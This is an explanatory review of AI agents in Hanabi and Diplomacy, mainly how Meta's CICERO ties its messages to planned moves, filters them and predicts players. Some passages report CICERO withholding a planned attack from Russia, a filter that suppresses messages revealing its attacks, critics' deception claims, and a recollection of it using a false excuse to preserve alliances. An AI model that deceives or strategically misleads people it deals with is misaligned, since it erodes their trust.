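| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 8.3% | 12.1 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 30.8% | 2.9 |

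People took about the same literal risks with all three partners but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Two participants made 53% of all the plays, which could have distorted the averages, but all 22 participants who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap between literal risk and failure rate with Full.

Taken literally, Outer's hints ruled out 39% of the remaining possibilities for the cards in the hand, compared with about 36% for Full and Intentional. But only 43.5% of the cards Outer pointed out were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional, so people who treated Outer's hints as requests to play often lost a life.

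A larger gap doesn't mean a better team, either. Full had the largest gap but scored lower than Intentional, because Full also took risks based on its interpretation of human hints. About 15% of its own plays failed, and its teams lost all their lives in 61% of games, compared with 26% for Intentional's teams.

### A large gap without human conventions

Fukushima and colleagues also measured off-belief agents, whose first level treats past moves as random and whose higher levels each read more into them. They played 1,000 games at each level, with two copies of the same agent:

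| Level | Literal failure probability | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The higher levels take greater literal risks and fail less often than the first, as expected if the gap reflects implied communication. However, the theory doesn't guarantee that the gap rises steadily with level, and these games used only one trained agent per level. None of the agents had learned from human games, yet the gap at level 5 is close to that of human pairs. The size of a gap doesn't measure how much information the partner's choices carried, and a large gap doesn't show that people would make the same choices.

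A gap can also arise without a shared convention. To test the measure, Fukushima and colleagues first simulated partners who meet the three conditions exactly. Over about two million plays, the gap was −0.01 points, close to zero as it should be. They then simulated rule-based partners who prefer to hint playable cards, and the gap ranged from +1.15 to +15.50 points across pairs of agents. It was largest when the partner was IGGI and the other player always played the newest card in the last hint. In that pairing, the literal failure probability was 46.7%, but only 31.2% of the plays failed.

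Neither program in that pair expects anything of the other, so they don't share a convention as David Lewis defines it, which requires mutual expectations. Their fixed rules just happen to fit. A helpful partner and a player who trusts hints are therefore enough to produce a positive gap. Fukushima and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can't distinguish a player who reads hints as instructions from one who has learned from experience which hinted cards tend to succeed, or from one whose partner has adapted to a fixed habit. They suggest experiments that swap partners to separate these cases.

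The measure also helps answer the earlier question of whether language models rely mainly on literal information. Fukushima and colleagues paired five configurations of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6 with a new version of Full. Full's gap was between +11.8 and +37.8 points, so the models' hints carried more than their literal content. As receivers, the models were far more cautious. GPT-5.4 played cards that were literally certain to succeed 96% of the time, so its own gap could only be very small. The prompt may have encouraged this caution by including an analysis of each card's possible identities. Each pairing covered only 50 games, most of them cut off after 30 rounds.

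### What move prediction can show

piKL3 uses a clone of human play, trained on BoardGameArena records, that predicts almost two-thirds of human moves. The clone can learn from these records that people usually play a lone red card right after a hint about it. piKL3's belief network can learn the other half of the convention, that such a card is usually playable, from games the clone plays with itself. The agent can therefore learn what a hint implies as a statistical association, without representing why the partner gave it. This may be all an agent needs in familiar positions.

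The convention exists because the partner would have given a different hint if they hadn't wanted the card played. Intentional represents this reasoning directly, though crudely, by simulating how the partner would react to each hint. Its prediction rule works without a record of a similar position. Eger and colleagues suggest replacing the rule with one learned from game logs, which would combine this kind of reasoning with data on how people respond.

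An agent's accuracy in ordinary games can't show which kind of model it has, because both kinds predict the same move whenever players follow the convention. Their predictions differ when a good player has a reason to depart from it. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, an essay by an experienced player, quotes a warning from the H-Group's strategy document that conventions are not laws. In his experience, advanced play consists of judgment calls, and an efficient clue may not be worth giving if the partner might misread it. A person who receives an unusual hint can consider what the partner could have meant, while a clone has few examples of responses to such hints to copy.

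People can also change conventions by agreement. H-Group players settle on theirs at the beginning of a game, and two players could agree to use the other system's discard rule and start playing immediately. A clone would keep predicting moves based on the old rule until the players' moves revealed the change, and perhaps even then if it had trained on few such games. Testing a clone on games by players who follow a different published system would show how much of its accuracy depends on familiar patterns.

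## How CICERO ties its messages to planned moves

Hanabi's rules limit players to hints, but players in full-press Diplomacy can tell each other what they plan, so an agent has to talk sensibly about moves as well as choose them. CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. A partner who receives a message about an impossible move, or two contradictory proposals, may choose to work with someone else.

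A language model trained only to imitate human messages can write plausible text that is unrelated to the agent's plans. Bakhtin and colleagues also train CICERO's language model to imitate people, but they control it through planned moves, which they call the message's intent.

### What an intent is

The intent of a message is the most likely set of actions that its sender and recipient will take if they exchange no more messages. It covers both players' orders from the current turn through the next movement turn. For example, if Italy asks Austria for support into Bulgaria, the intent might be that Italy moves to Bulgaria and Austria supports the move.

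An intent can include only plausible moves. Italy may want Austria to abandon Vienna, but an intent can't include that move if Austria is very unlikely to make it.

CICERO's intents differ from promises. A player makes a promise to someone else in words and can break it, whereas the recipient of a message never sees CICERO's intent, which CICERO recomputes every time it sends or receives a message. Studying promises therefore takes separate records of plans, messages and orders. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues collected all three in 24 games between CICERO and people. They logged CICERO's intents and asked the human players to enter their planned orders before each round of talks. They count a commitment as broken if a player agrees to an order in a message and then doesn't submit it. They count a player as persuaded if a suggested order was missing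 from the player's original plan but appears in the final orders.

Philosophers usually mean more by an intention than a set of orders. In Donald Davidson's early account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the intention behind an action comes from a reason, meaning that the person favors actions of a certain kind and believes this is one of them. CICERO's intents contain orders but no reasons for them. Half of each intent also concerns another player's choices, which CICERO can predict or try to influence but can't decide. CICERO's intents come closest to Michael Bratman's view, quoted by Sinhababu (2013) in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, that intentions are attitudes that control conduct. CICERO's own orders in its latest intent control its conduct because it submits them when the turn ends.

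### Adding intents to the game records

webDiplomacy.net supplied records of 125,261 games. Dialogue was included for 40,408 of them, which contained 12,901,662 messages, or about 319 per game. The researchers started from R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters pretrained on internet text. They trained it further to predict each message in the records from a text description of the situation, which included the conversations so far, the board, recent orders and the sender's rating. During play, they set the rating to the top of five bands so that the model would imitate better players.

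The model also needed the intent of each message as an input, but players don't record their intents. The orders they submitted at the end of the turn are an imperfect substitute for two reasons. The first is that plans change during a conversation. In one of the paper's examples, England offers to support France's unit in Belgium. France replies that the unit is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. The final orders fit the end of this conversation but not England's first offer.

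The second problem is lying. If a player promises support and then attacks, labeling the message with the player's final orders pairs a friendly message with a hostile plan. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to offer support when planning an attack. More generally, if the labels are often unrelated to the messages, the model learns to ignore the labels, and the agent can't use them to control what it writes.

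The researchers therefore trained a second network, the intent model, to work out what each message proposed:

1. They estimated which turns involved lying. They asked a dialogue model without intents how likely a message such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn.
2. They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the intent model on the rest to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation.
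3. For each message in the records, they gave the intent model the conversation up to and including that message. They then added two invented messages, one from each player, stating that they had entered those orders. The predicted orders became the message's label.
4. They trained the dialogue model to predict every message from the situation and its label.

The score in the first step is

$$L(s_{t+1}, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

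where $M$ is the set of accusations, $D_t$ is the turn's dialogue, $s_{t+1}$ is the position at the start of the next turn, and $P_{i \to j}$ is the probability that player $i$ would send the message to player $j$. This needs no hand-labeled lies. But it probably misses lies that the victim wouldn't complain about, and it may remove honest turns on which a misunderstanding would lead to the same complaint.

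The invented confirmations in the third step also change what the labels mean. An intent is, by definition, what the players would do if they stopped talking, and they may well not act on a request that got no answer. With the confirmations, the label is closer to what they would do if both had accepted the proposal. This suits the purpose better, because a request for support gets a label that includes the support.

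To test the labels, members of the team went through 194 messages by hand and wrote down the orders each one mentioned. "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", for instance, mentions one order, for the army in Munich. A prediction counted as correct if it contained those orders. The *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* report how each addition improved the result:

| Intent model | Predictions that contain the orders in the message |
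|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Starting from a network trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% |
| Also adding the invented confirmations | 93% |
| Also training only on turns judged truthful | 97% |

The whole gain is about 39 messages, about eight of which come from removing the likely lies. The 77% comes from a model that already predicts orders from the conversation, so it doesn't measure how well the orders actually played would have worked as labels. The test also covers only the orders a message mentions, whereas an intent includes orders for all the other units.

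### Supplying the plan during play

Let $x$ be the situation, $z$ an intent and $y$ a message. The probability that a person writes $y$ is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

The first factor describes how people talk about a given plan, and the second describes which plans they talk about. During play, CICERO keeps the first factor and replaces the second with its own choice of plan. Its plans can therefore be better than those of the people in the records, while its language stays close to theirs. The dialogue model is never trained for a higher score, so its English can't drift the way self-play agents' conventions do.

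The plan comes from a version of piKL that takes the conversation into account. For its own half of the intent, CICERO uses the single set of orders it currently plans to play, to keep its words consistent with its moves. For the recipient's half, it considers only orders that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely orders in each of two models. One is the planner's prediction of what the recipient will do, and the other is a network trained on the labeled records to predict which plans people would discuss next. From these orders, CICERO picks the ones that give it the highest expected score.

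Suppose both models give three possible French replies probabilities of 50%, 30% and 4%. The cutoff is 5%, so CICERO won't propose the third, however much CICERO would gain from it. If the second is better for CICERO than the first, it proposes the second. So the recipient's half of the intent is a plausible proposal but not necessarily the most likely outcome. For later turns, CICERO uses only the network that imitates human plans, because the future is too uncertain to justify more computation.

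Intents also affect when CICERO speaks. A separate network learned from the records when to send a message, but most players in those records talk too little. The top 5% sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. The researchers added a rule that CICERO should try to write to a player whenever its initial intent has them supporting or convoying each other's units or attacking a common opponent. After the first two years of a game, this rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns.

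### One position, three plans

The paper shows what the dialogue model writes for England in a single position when the researchers give it different intents:

| England's plan | To France | To Germany | To Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy an army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway without threatening Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support into Belgium, arguing that France will fall | Mentions a chance at Belgium and a need for help into Denmark next year |
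| Convoy an army to Norway and send a fleet against Russia in the Barents Sea | Asks about the plan for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |
| Convoy an army to Norway and support France into Belgium to keep Germany out | Offers support into Belgium | Asks whether Germany will block Russia | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |

When England's plan changes, its request to France for help in Belgium becomes an offer of help there. Its messages to Russia are the same under the second and third plans, although only the second includes an attack on Russia. England tells Germany about the fleet bound for the Barents Sea but doesn't mention it to Russia. An intent makes messages fit the planned moves without requiring the sender to reveal all of them. Critics, including *AI Deception* (2023), accuse CICERO of more than omitting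 information.

### What the ratings measured

To find out how much the intents helped, the researchers compared three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations from human games. The simplest version had only the conversation, the second also had the board and recent orders, and the third had intents as well. Two expert players rated the messages before any filtering:

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the position | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
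|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| Also the game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| Also the intent (CICERO) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Even the models that never saw the plan wrote messages consistent with it most of the time, probably because many messages would fit almost any plan. The number of messages that conflicted with the plan is more informative, and it fell from 30 to 21 when the model was given the game state and to 9 when it was also given the intent. Most of the improvement in consistency with the position came from the game state, while the intent added only about four more correct messages out of 126.

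The raters had co-written the paper. They knew that a model had written every message, though not which one, and had picked the situations because they were interesting. The results are therefore good evidence that the model follows its intents, but they don't show how often it makes mistakes in ordinary play.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the messages people wrote, and lower is better. Part of the improvement from intents is expected, because the intent model reads each message before labeling it, so the label contains information about the text the dialogue model has to predict. The lower perplexity shows that the dialogue model uses the labels, as the researchers wanted, but it doesn't show that people would prefer its messages.

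In games between programs, intents did not measurably improve the score. One copy of CICERO averaged 32.0% against six agents that imitated human play and dialogue, while a version without intents or filters averaged 35.5%. Each average had a standard error of about 1.8 points. Against six copies of CICERO, the version without intents scored 14.5%, almost exactly an equal share among the seven players.

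The first comparison is a poor test of what the messages say. In the human records, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so the imitators respond to the number of messages, and an agent without filters sends more. A team member posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official said the team had not tried a version without intents on people because it would probably frustrate the players, who would quickly recognize it as an AI. CICERO's league result therefore reflects the whole system, and nobody has measured how much of it comes from intents.

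### Filtering the messages

The dialogue model still makes mistakes, so CICERO generates several candidate messages and rejects some of them. Its largest filter is a set of 16 classifiers that detect nonsense, each trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones. The researchers made the corrupted messages by swapping place names, removing parts of the preceding conversation, or having a weaker model fill in missing words without access to the board state. CICERO discards a message if any of the 16 classifiers gives it a high enough probability of being nonsense.

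On 362 messages that experts had annotated, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense. On the 1,448 messages used to set its thresholds, it caught 90.2% of the nonsense and rejected 63.2% of all messages. Since 348 of these messages were nonsense, it must have rejected about 314 bad messages and 601 good ones. Nonsense made up 24% of the messages before filtering and about 6% after. Rejecting a good message mostly wastes computing time, because the model can write another. The researchers worried that the filter would favor short, bland messages, but the median length fell by only 7.3%. In games with people, the filter rejected 53% of messages.

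A second filter checks whether a message matches the intent. A network that predicts orders from conversations estimates the probability of CICERO's planned orders with and without the message. If CICERO, playing England, plans to convoy an army to Norway but drafts a message about taking it to Belgium, the probability of the Norway plan falls, and CICERO discards the message.

On a set of 1,013 messages, this filter caught 13 of the 20 mismatches (65%). It also rejected about 240 of the other messages (24%). The researchers chose the filter's threshold on the same set, so it may do somewhat worse on new messages. An expert reviewed five games between copies of CICERO and found that most of the messages the filter removed were vague rather than contradictory, and that the dialogue was better without them.

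The third filter deals with strategic blunders. Because CICERO's messages reflect its actual plans, it might warn a neighbor of its own planned attack. For each of eight candidate messages, CICERO predicts how the recipient would play after reading it, then estimates its own score if it goes ahead with its planned orders. A message that reveals the attack makes a defense more likely, so it gets a lower estimate. If the best and worst estimates differ by at least 0.7 percentage points of score, or by a factor of 1.1, CICERO drops the three worst messages and picks one of the others at random.

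The researchers set these limits so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When experts preferred one message to another in such situations, they preferred one that had passed the filter 62% of the time, slightly better than chance. The filter drops the worst messages instead of always sending the best one, to prevent blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

Simpler rules block insults, exact repetitions, strings of very short messages and mentions of subjects the model has no information about, such as time zones and previous games. These rules rejected about 15% of a sample of 1,330 messages.

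Some errors still get through. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives an example from a test game. CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy to move a unit to Venice, then wrote that it didn't like the move. Italy pointed out that Austria had suggested it.

### What a list of orders leaves out

CICERO asks questions and gives reasons, as the messages from England show, but its planner doesn't choose these questions or reasons. The language model produced the argument that France will fall, as something a person with that plan might write. The planner had settled only which orders the message should fit. Bakhtin and colleagues say their intents can't control dialogue well when it is used to ask questions, explain actions or strategically reveal information. The language model was known to be weak at explanations, so one of the 16 nonsense classifiers specializes in false justifications. It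 flagged 18.8% of messages in games with people.

During development, the researchers considered broader intents that would also have specified a message's tone, third parties' moves or which planned orders to discuss. They decided against these because they are harder to label in human messages, are harder for the planner to choose, and would more often require the language model to write messages unlike those it had learned from.

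Much of human negotiation falls outside this representation. Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators mark the game actions in 8,878 utterances from human Diplomacy games, and about half (4,412) contained none. One example is a player's remark that they would think about an idea. These utterances can still matter, since a player who is putting off an answer may be talking to another player.

CICERO's most serious omission may be that it doesn't model how a message will affect another player's attitude later in the game. It reasons about dialogue only in terms of the orders for the current turn. Suppose France can take a center from England now, or leave it alone and tell England so, in the hope of an alliance that lasts for years. CICERO's value function may favor leaving the center alone if that leads to a better position, but the planner can't calculate what the reassuring message is worth.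 It also can't calculate the benefit of apologizing after an attack, or of sending a friendly message to a distant power that it isn't dealing with this year.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes negotiation more broadly, classifying messages by the tactics they use. The study took 1,000 negotiation phases from human games on webDiplomacy, had language models write the next reply, and used another language model to score the tactics. One tested model, a small one trained for mathematical and coding problems, differed markedly from people.

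In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), general-purpose language models play the full game and write down their intents in words. After each round of talks, the model is prompted to record the moves it has agreed to, whether it intends to carry them out, and its relationship with other powers on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. Unlike CICERO's intents, these notes can include promises and friendships. But a search can compare two sets of orders by their expected scores much more easily than two descriptions of a friendship.

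## How CICERO predicts people from what they say

CICERO's planner has to find good moves for the language model to discuss, and which moves are good depends on what the other six players will do. In full-press Diplomacy, their messages are some of the best evidence of their plans, but players lie, and CICERO has access only to its own conversations. Bakhtin and colleagues handle these problems mainly by making piKL's anchor policy depend on the conversation.

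### Three replies from England

The anchor policy in Diplodocus predicts orders from the board and recent moves. CICERO's anchor policy also uses messages, so a new message can change every probability. As before, piKL multiplies the anchor probability of each set of orders by $e^{Q/\lambda}$, which grows with the score those orders would earn the player. The prediction therefore starts from what people usually do after such a conversation and shifts toward orders that would earn this player a higher score.

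In the paper's example, CICERO plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to end. CICERO suggests that England turn on Russia while France turns on Italy. The paper shows what CICERO plans after three possible replies:

| England's reply | CICERO's plan |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic | Withdraws the fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast, expecting England to retreat 85% of the time |
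| Refuses, because France has fought it all game and might attack again | Attacks Edinburgh with the fleet and keeps its armies on the coast, expecting England to attack about 90% of the time |
| Agrees to leave if France also moves its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium | Withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast |

In the third case, the search finds that giving up Kiel and Holland would leave France too exposed, so CICERO accepts only the safe part of the deal.

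CICERO gives a promise less weight when the player has more to gain by breaking it, without ever classifying the message as true or false. Suppose that after a friendly reply the anchor gives England an 85% chance of withdrawing and a 15% chance of attacking. Suppose also that half of all players have a lambda of 0.3 and mostly do what the conversation suggests, while the other half have a lambda of 0.01 and mostly look for a higher score. If attacking would earn England half a percentage point of score more than withdrawing, piKL predicts an attack 19% of the time. If it would earn five points more, the prediction rises to 57%.

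The example shows how the method is meant to work in one position. Bakhtin and colleagues do not report how often such predictions came true in games with people.

### How a false thank-you misleads a clone

A clone that predicts moves from dialogue is easy to manipulate. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which England's opening naturally leads to a convoy to Norway, which the clone predicts with a probability of about 94%. Russia, which would much prefer England to go to Belgium, then thanks England for agreeing to convoy its army to Belgium. England never agreed, but the clone now gives the Belgium convoy a probability of 85%.

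In the human records, when one player thanks another for agreeing to a move, they have usually made that agreement. The agreement causes both the thanks and the move, but the clone learns only that the thanks and the move occur together. If an agent simply played the clone's moves, a neighbor could redirect its army with one message thanking it for an agreement they never made.

CICERO also compares the expected scores of the two convoys. It uses a lambda of 0.003 when choosing its own orders. If the clone gives Belgium 85% and Norway 5% after Russia's message, Belgium has an advantage of 0.003 × ln(85/5), or about 0.85 percentage points of score. CICERO still chooses Norway if Norway's expected score is higher by more than that. Bakhtin and colleagues say that planning eliminates the weakness. That is right for mistakes that would lose a lot of expected score, but a false thank-you could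 still tip the choice between two nearly equal plans.

The same confusion can affect CICERO's estimates of the effects of its own messages. Its filter for strategic blunders predicts how each draft would change the recipient's orders, and a clone might predict that thanking Russia for a retreat will make Russia retreat. Search, which the developers call a partial remedy, reduces this error by lowering the probability of orders that would hurt Russia.

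### One prediction for each conversation

Diplodocus runs one joint search over all seven players. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit a game with private messages. If Italy and Austria secretly agree on a move to Venice, a joint search would let France respond to a plan it knows nothing about. It would also treat players' choices as independent, although some players will have coordinated in conversations that CICERO can't see.

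CICERO therefore uses pairwise piKL, which makes a separate prediction for each of the other six players. For a given player, such as England, it works as follows:

1. The dialogue-conditional clone computes an anchor policy for CICERO and one for England, using only the conversation between the two of them, the board and recent orders.
2. CICERO draws up a list of 35 plausible sets of orders for each of them. Half of the 60 initial candidates come from the clone and half from a policy trained by self-play, which finds good moves that people often miss. CICERO keeps the 35 that the clone considers most likely.
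3. In each of 256 iterations, CICERO and England each draw a lambda, as in DiL-piKL, and then a set of orders.
4. The self-play policy supplies orders for the other five players that fit the orders just drawn. It does not use any dialogue.
5. The value network scores the resulting position, and the search updates its estimates for CICERO and England.

The resulting policy for England does not depend on anything France or Germany told CICERO. The other five players still affect it, because the self-play policy predicts how people usually coordinate in such a position.

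The six possible lambdas range from 0.001 to 0.3. CICERO scales them up in positions where the likely outcomes vary more, because its developers noticed that people seem less sensitive to small differences in score when more is at stake. If outcomes vary three times as much as they typically do at the start of a game, the lambdas are about three times as large. On the first turn, CICERO also multiplies them by ten to get a human-like variety of openings.

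### Combining the predictions

Predicting the six other players separately can produce mismatched moves. In an example from the supplement, Germany has privately agreed to support a French move to either the Ruhr or Munich, and CICERO has no information about which one they chose. If CICERO predicts France and Germany separately, it will often predict that France moves to one region while Germany supports a move to the other.

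To correct this, CICERO samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders from the separate predictions and gives each combination $a$ the weight

$$w(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(a)}{\prod_j \pi_{\text{RL}}(a_j)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the self-play policy. The numerator is the probability that all these orders occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the players chose independently. Combinations that tend to go together get a weight above 1.

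Suppose the self-play policy considers both regions equally likely for each player, but expects their orders to match 90% of the time. France has told CICERO enough to make Munich 80% likely, while Germany has given nothing away:

| France moves to | Germany supports a move to | Separate predictions | Weight | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Munich | 0.40 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| Munich | Ruhr | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
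| Ruhr | Munich | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 0.10 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The orders now match 90% of the time. Talking to France has also raised CICERO's estimate of the probability that Germany supports Munich from 50% to 74%.

Finally, CICERO picks the set of orders $a_i$ that maximizes

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \ln \tau_i(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the reweighted prediction for the other players and $\tau_i$ is the clone's policy for CICERO, given its conversations. The penalty is small. CICERO will choose a set of orders that the clone considers ten times less likely than another if it expects to gain more than 0.7 points. With a lambda near the bottom of the range it uses for other players, CICERO mostly expects people to act in line with their conversations but gives itself more freedom to depart from its own.

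### Learning values without simulating talk

All these calculations need a value function. Bakhtin and colleagues had only about 100,000 final results from human games, which are a very noisy measure of how good a position was several game years earlier. They turned to self-play with a human anchor, as they had for Diplodocus. But good players coordinate by talking, and generating conversations for a huge number of self-play games would have required far too much computation.

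They left out the conversations and kept their effect on moves. People in the records talked before they moved, so their orders already reflect what they agreed. A network trained to predict all seven players' orders together learns, for example, that a French move to Munich usually comes with German support, even if it never sees a message. Bakhtin and colleagues use this network as a single anchor shared by all players, in a method they call CoShar piKL (correlated and shared piKL). The policy over complete combinations of orders $a$ is

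$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\left\{\sum_i \frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right\}$$

Here $\tau(a)$ is the joint anchor's probability for the whole combination, and $Q_i(a_i)$ is player $i$'s expected score from their own orders. If the players' choices were independent under the anchor, this would be ordinary piKL. In the example above, independent anchors would give each of the four combinations 25%, while the joint anchor gives the two matching combinations 45% each. The search then favors combinations with better orders but keeps much of the extra probability on matching ones.

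The full calculation isn't feasible because 35 candidates for each of the seven players give more than 64 billion combinations. During training, the program samples from independent policies, reweights the samples the same way CICERO does during play, and moves the network slightly toward the result. It takes only one such step per position and relies on the many positions in self-play to move the network the rest of the way. The anchor never changes.

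This approach assumes that future players will coordinate roughly as people did in the recorded games, and that the board and recent orders are enough to judge a position. The value network gives the same estimate whether England trusts France or has just sworn revenge, unless their orders reveal the difference. It also scores an order according to what the other players usually do when someone gives it. If France usually moves to Munich only with German support, the estimate for that move includes the support, so it is too high if France tries the move without asking.

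Bakhtin and colleagues tested the value function with two kinds of opponents. One group consisted of six clones whose orders a single network chose together, as if they had talked. The other was a mixed pool of agents that searched independently:

| Source of the value function | Score against coordinating clones | Score in a pool of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, players treated separately | 45% | 17% |
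| Human games, players treated jointly | 46% | 15% |
| Diplodocus's self-play method | 47% | 26% |
| CICERO's self-play method | 55% | 22% |

The standard errors are about one point. CICERO's value function does better when other players coordinate and worse when they don't, as expected if it has learned the value of coordination. Full-press Diplomacy should resemble the first test more, although the coordinating clones are closely related to the anchor.

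### Forty league games

Bakhtin and colleagues entered CICERO anonymously in a league on webDiplomacy.net, where it played 40 games against 82 people between August 19 and October 13, 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Games ended after the game year 1908 at the latest and used sum-of-squares scoring.

CICERO's average score was 25.8% and its opponents' was 12.4%, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. In the full list of results, it ranked fourth of the 46 who played more than one game, which the paper reports as the top 10%. It came tenth among all 83 participants, but six of the nine people above it had played only once. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

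The paper gives no standard error for CICERO's league average. Diplodocus's averages over 50 no-press games had standard errors of about four points, and CICERO's is probably similar. CICERO's average is therefore clearly above an equal share, but its exact rank is less certain. The best of the 19 regulars averaged 35.1% over 11 games, and the third averaged 24.5% over six. Unlike the Elo ratings in the no-press tournament, the league averages don't adjust for the strength of opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues' claim of human-level play is reasonable for this league, but the league didn't test CICERO against the world's best players.

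The format probably helped CICERO. The blog post *On the Diplomacy AI* argues that five-minute negotiations leave people very little time to think but hardly affect a program. CICERO ran a separate machine for each of its six conversations and could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds, while a person has to handle them one at a time. The post also says that hidden bots can act in their own interest after a betrayal without other players anticipating it, and that CICERO would probably do relatively worse with longer negotiations. Bakhtin and colleagues also suspect that time pressure helped CICERO's mistakes go unnoticed, and say longer formats would be harder.

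The blogger Zvi, judging from a sample game with six bots and one person, called CICERO's tactics mediocre and its strategy lousy. One of CICERO's developers replied in a comment that expert players generally considered its tactics and strategy extremely strong and saw more room for improvement in the dialogue.

### Talk or tactics

The most direct way to find out how much talking helped would be to enter a silent CICERO in the same league, which nobody has done. Bakhtin and colleagues did run such tests in games between programs, with one agent against six copies of another. The imitation agents in the table copy both the moves and the messages of people:

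| Single agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six copies of CICERO |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| CICERO sending no messages | 13.7% | – |
| CICERO sending no messages and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| CICERO with a value function from human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

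The standard errors are between 0.5 and 2 points. Talking seems to help a great deal against imitation agents, but, as in the test without intents, these agents respond mainly to the number of messages. It is harder to win by talking against copies of CICERO, where ignoring all dialogue lowered the score by about four points and replacing the self-play value function lowered it by about six. The imitation agent scored only 4.5%, which shows how badly human-like moves and messages do without planning.

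The league games provide some evidence about people. Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders CICERO would have given at the start of each turn, before any talk, with its final orders. They counted how often a support for another player's move, given or received by CICERO, matched a move the other player actually made. The final orders produced 2.6 such matches per game, compared with 2.1 for the orders planned before talking and 1.6 for the orders Diplodocus would have given. The human players averaged 3.5.

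CICERO therefore used its conversations to coordinate, though less successfully than people did. The comparison probably understates the effect of talking, because the other players' orders are the same in both cases. If CICERO's messages persuaded Austria to move to Bulgaria, that move is included even when the program evaluates the orders CICERO had planned before talking.

CICERO's messages may also have helped preserve alliances after it acted against a partner's wishes. In Dharna and colleagues' collection, Markus Zijlstra recalls that CICERO often went silent once it had settled on a plan a player would dislike, because the filter for strategic blunders rejected every draft. On the next turn, it would often apologize for not seeing the player's message in time. Players frequently accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, as long as CICERO didn't use it on them repeatedly. This is one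 developer's recollection, but it describes a benefit that wouldn't show up in a count of matched supports.

Some successful messages depend on tactics. In a test game with one of the developers, CICERO played France and wanted to keep Tunis, which Turkey also wanted, so it suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey called those targets impossible, but agreed after CICERO spelled out a route by sea. An agent that negotiated better but planned worse might not have found that argument.

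Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how the content of messages affects CICERO's results in 180 games between seven copies of it. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three either wrote normally, sent only messages about game actions, or sent random messages from old games. Copies that sent only messages about game actions did best, earning 0.2 more supply centers than copies that sent random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

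So the content of messages made little difference among copies of CICERO. But copies share the same networks and can predict each other well without talking. The experiment doesn't show how a person would react to seven years of random messages.

### Games with people who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy forums for 24 games between CICERO and people. Each game had two to four people, and copies of CICERO filled the other seats. The players knew that at least one opponent was a program. They had ten minutes per turn, and a game usually ended after 14 movement turns.

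CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but its copies held 99 of the 168 seats (59%), so they would have won about 14 games if all the players were equally good. If each game were an independent draw with that probability, CICERO would win 20 or more about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that CICERO was the stronger player, but much weaker evidence than the raw win rate suggests. Having several copies at the table also left each person with fewer human partners to ally with.

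The supply center counts support the same conclusion. With the seven powers weighted equally, CICERO finished with an average of 6.0 centers and people with 3.3. CICERO's lead was largest as Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and Turkey (6.9 against 1.1), and close to zero as Italy. The numbers for single powers are unreliable, since people played England only five times. CICERO still won with the longer turns, although ten minutes is still short for a game that people often play over days.

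It did much worse at persuasion, meaning getting players to give orders they had not already planned. People and CICERO both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages:

| Sender | Success with people | Success with CICERO |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| CICERO | 10.9% | 7.0% |

An automatic parser extracted the suggestions from the messages. About 81% of the cases it flagged as persuasion matched expert labels, and it found 72% of the cases the experts labeled as persuasion. These errors affect the exact rates but probably don't explain a twofold difference.

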